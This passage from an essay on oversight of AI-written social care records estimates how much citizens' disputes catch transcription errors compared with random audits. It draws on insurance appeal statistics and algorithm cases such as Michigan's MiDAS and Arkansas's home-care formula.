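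The corrected errors also aren't typical of the rest. Suppose half of the 500 errors are inventions, which 90% of readers notice, and half are omissions, which 30% notice. The council still corrects about 14 errors, but about 11 of them are inventions. A manager who looked only at successful disputes would conclude that the tool produces three times as many inventions as omissions.

### Disputes as an alarm

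Citron's argument suggests that a single dispute can be worth much more than one corrected note if it leads the council to a fault in the tool. Otherwise, the fourteen corrections in the example would be a poor result. In that example, 18 of the 500 people dispute their error, so each error has a 3.6% chance of being disputed. If one bad template caused 100 of the errors, the chance that at least one of them is disputed is 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

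| Notes with the same fault | Chance of at least one dispute | Chance that a random audit of 300 notes includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10, in records people can request | 31% | 11% |
| 100, in records people can request | 97% | 70% |
| 100, in records the council withholds | 0% | 70% |

Disputes correct few errors, but they can be better than a modest audit at detecting rare faults in records that people can see. Of the two, only the audit can detect faults in withheld records.

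The calculation assumes that each person decides independently and is equally likely to object. If staff use the bad template mainly with families who speak little English, the chance of a dispute could be much lower. The calculation also assumes that the council investigates the cause of every dispute. If it investigates only one in five, the chance that it traces the template falls from 97% to about 51%. The other disputes may still end in a corrected note, which would satisfy the people who complained but leave the template in use.

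### Who appeals and who wins

American health insurance has much better data on challenges than social care does. Patients normally get a notice when an insurer refuses to pay, so they know there is a decision to challenge, but they rarely appeal. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in a thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, and patients took only about 4% of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

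Some patients had good reasons not to appeal, because the denial was correct or the bill was small. But many didn't know they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

People challenge more refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that mainly cover Americans over 65 and often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of denials were appealed and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Patients and doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. Some of the first requests may also have lacked documents that the appeals supplied.

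The denials that nobody appealed matter more for oversight. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. They reversed roughly 380,000 of those decisions on appeal, but nobody appealed some 3.6 million others. If one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, about 360,000 wrong decisions stood, nearly as many as the appeals overturned. Nobody knows the real proportion, because appeals can't reveal it.

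Who reviews an appeal may also affect the result. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, among the largest insurers in 2025, appeals against refusals of non-urgent treatment succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% on the marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder the first time. Automatic review is only one possible explanation for the higher success rate, because the plans differ in other ways and rates varied from 40% to over 90% among Medicare Advantage insurers alone. Still, a council could try sending every refused correction to an outside reviewer without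 making the person apply again.

Disputes probably provide less oversight of administrative records than of insurance decisions. A patient who needs an operation often has a doctor who also wants the insurer to pay for it. A mother who objects to a social worker's note usually has no such ally, and nobody writes to tell her that the note has counted against her.

### Errors that nobody wants to dispute

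People have little reason to challenge an error that helps them, and some researchers define contestability in a way that excludes such errors. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving people information they can use to demand that an unfavourable decision be revoked.

The Victorian child-protection report described a sign of danger as good parenting. The parents had no reason to complain, and their child was too young to object. If 150 of the 500 errors in the council example were also ones that nobody would dispute, corrections would fall from 14 to 10, and none of those 10 would protect a child in that position.

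Relying on complaints could also make the tool worse. If the vendor changes it only after someone complains, the vendor will work to prevent false reports of danger but won't hear about real dangers the tool failed to report. A tool that omitted every alarming remark might get very few disputes. Citron described the opposite imbalance in airport security. If a terrorist got onto a plane, the government might study why the software had failed, but it would probably not investigate why the software had flagged a four-year-old. She warned that correcting only one kind of error tends to build bias into a system.

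One option is to let someone other than the person affected object. Almada's minimum includes third parties, and Landau and colleagues suggest that representatives or advocates take part on behalf of children when agencies design and assess these systems. In care proceedings in England, the court normally appoints a guardian to represent the child's interests. The guardian could ask for the recordings behind reassuring passages as well as alarming ones. But most children in a council's files have no court case and no guardian, so the council's auditors need to check those children's files for false reassurance.

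### People who are least able to dispute

Disputing a record takes time, confidence and usually some skill with official letters. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people often can't afford a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that an appeal can mean taking time away from work or caring for a relative. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some said they didn't know how, and others didn't expect a response.

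The law professor Aziz Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that there is no reason to expect people to appeal only when a machine is wrong, or to expect the errors they appeal to be representative. Suppose a system for predicting exam grades favours wealthier schools. Wealthier families are also more likely to appeal a low grade, and some may win a higher grade than their child deserves. The appeals could then increase both the number of wrong grades and the gap between rich and poor students.

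The same thing could happen with the council's notes. Besides the 500 wrong notes, the tool wrote 24,500 correct ones. If 12% of the people with correct notes read them, as in the example, 2,940 people would do so. If 5% of those readers disputed a true statement that they disliked, and the council gave in to a tenth of those disputes, it would introduce about 15 new errors, cancelling out the 14 corrections.

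A council can prevent much of this by listening to the recording before it changes the note. Huq also relies on research showing that people who override a simple statistical prediction tend to make it less accurate. That is a good reason to be careful about overriding a risk score, but checking whether a mother said "never" doesn't involve a prediction.

Huq wants people to have a right to a system that works well, enforced through mandatory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits supports this. In October 2013 the state began using software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. It flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and an investigation later found that about 85% of these findings, or roughly 34,000, were false. Because Michigan imposes large penalties for fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3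 million to $69 million, which gave it little reason to look for errors. When staff worked alongside MiDAS, about 44% of the fraud findings were still false, so adding a human helped but was far from enough.

Representatives can also help people who wouldn't complain alone. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and noyb has brought cases against OpenAI this way. Member states may also let these organisations complain without anyone's authorisation. This would be useful for errors that follow a pattern. For example, if a tool regularly gets the words of people with speech disorders wrong, a charity for them could challenge it without having to find a client willing to be named in the complaint. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for several kinds of group right to contest AI systems.

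An ombudsman who handles complaints about many councils may notice that several involve the same product. But ombudsmen and charities depend on somebody noticing a problem, so they can't replace audits of records that people never see.

### Fixing the entry but keeping the tool

An organisation can correct the disputed note, apologise and carry on using the tool that caused the mistake. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real cases in which people had challenged AI systems, and found that organisations often respond this way. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care people on Medicaid received, and nearly half had their hours cut substantially. The state made exceptions for individuals who sued, but resisted an audit or a change to the algorithm. It abandoned the system after more lawsuits and a public outcry.

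Even a court victory may not change a system quickly. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets and claimed the formula was a trade secret. People whose budgets had fallen argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement, but fourteen years into the dispute the state still hadn't fully implemented the replacement.

Challenges succeeded faster when the harm was obvious and the organisation had an easy alternative. The British government dropped its A-level grading algorithm in 2020, the same year students protested against it. Those students all got their results on the same day and could compare them. But people whose care notes contain errors from the same tool don't know about each other, and each may think the social worker made a mistake. Pi and colleagues relied on cases with public evidence, so their study can't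 show how often challenges succeed in general.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts, who also doubted that individual challenges would change much. One said that people want to fight for their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". Several thought collective action was better suited to challenging a whole system. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the Arkansas case.

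A council could connect disputes itself. It should record the tool, version and template involved in each one and review them together every month. Three complaints about invented risks may look unrelated if they reach different offices, but sorting disputes by template would show whether they involve the same one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends regular reviews of recurring issues and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes. If councils published such registers, with names and private details removed, one council could learn about a fault from another's disputes.

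### What the number of disputes can tell a manager

Landau and colleagues say that a high rate of challenges may point to flaws in a system. A low rate is much harder to interpret. Suppose one council gets 10 disputes a year about its AI notes and another gets 60. The first may have a better tool, or it may never have told people that the notes exist. If 100 people read their notes at the first council and 3,000 did at the second, then 10% of readers disputed them at the first and 2% at the second, and the first council probably has the worse notes. Managers should therefore count readers as well as disputes. This comparison can still mislead if the people who ask for their notes already suspect a problem.

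Making disputes easy could also produce more of them than staff can handle. One of Schmude and colleagues' experts predicted that institutions that do this properly "will be submerged by requests and contestation". Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, warns that having a person review every challenge could be far too much work. The large number of complaints about American credit bureaus suggests this fear is reasonable, particularly now that AI can write a complaint in seconds.

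In the council example, people would send 165 disputes a year, 18 about real errors and 147 about true statements. If checking a recording took an hour, one person could check them all in about four weeks. A council with a hundred times as many disputes would need another approach, such as grouping disputes by template and checking one group's recordings together, or giving priority to entries that could affect where a child lives. It shouldn't save time by assuming that most disputes are baseless. Most of them are in this example, but staff who relied on that assumption would miss the 18 real errors.

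### Measuring disputes against a random audit

A record-keeper can measure how much oversight disputes provide by auditing a random sample of records and checking how many of the errors the people concerned had already disputed. Suppose auditors compare 3,000 randomly chosen notes with their recordings and find 60 serious errors, six of which had been disputed. Disputes would then catch about 10% of serious errors, although with only 60 errors the true share could be from about 4% to 20%. If the rates in the earlier example were right, the auditors would expect only about two of the 60 errors to have been disputed.

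The auditors have to check each note as the worker first filed it. If they look only at the current version, errors that the council has already corrected after a dispute will be missing, and disputes will seem less useful than they are. People also need time to object, so the council could keep the sampled recordings for a year and count the disputes at the end. Staff shouldn't contact the people in the sample during that year, because a call about the note could prompt a dispute. If auditors find a dangerous error early, the council should correct it immediately and record that the audit found it first.

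A dispute should count only if it concerns the error that the auditors found. If a father complains about a wrong date and the auditors find an invented threat of violence in the same note, his complaint shouldn't count as a dispute about the threat.

The audit can also test how well the council handles disputes. If the council had rejected two of the six disputes, it would have refused to correct a third of the real errors that people reported.

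Finally, for each kind of error, the council should calculate the share that disputes catch. For example, 24 of the 60 errors might favour the person in the record or put somebody else at risk, and go undisputed. Disputes would then catch six of the other 36, or 17%. Giving people a plain-language copy of each new note about them might raise that figure, but it probably wouldn't help find the 24, so the council would have to assign auditors to look for those.
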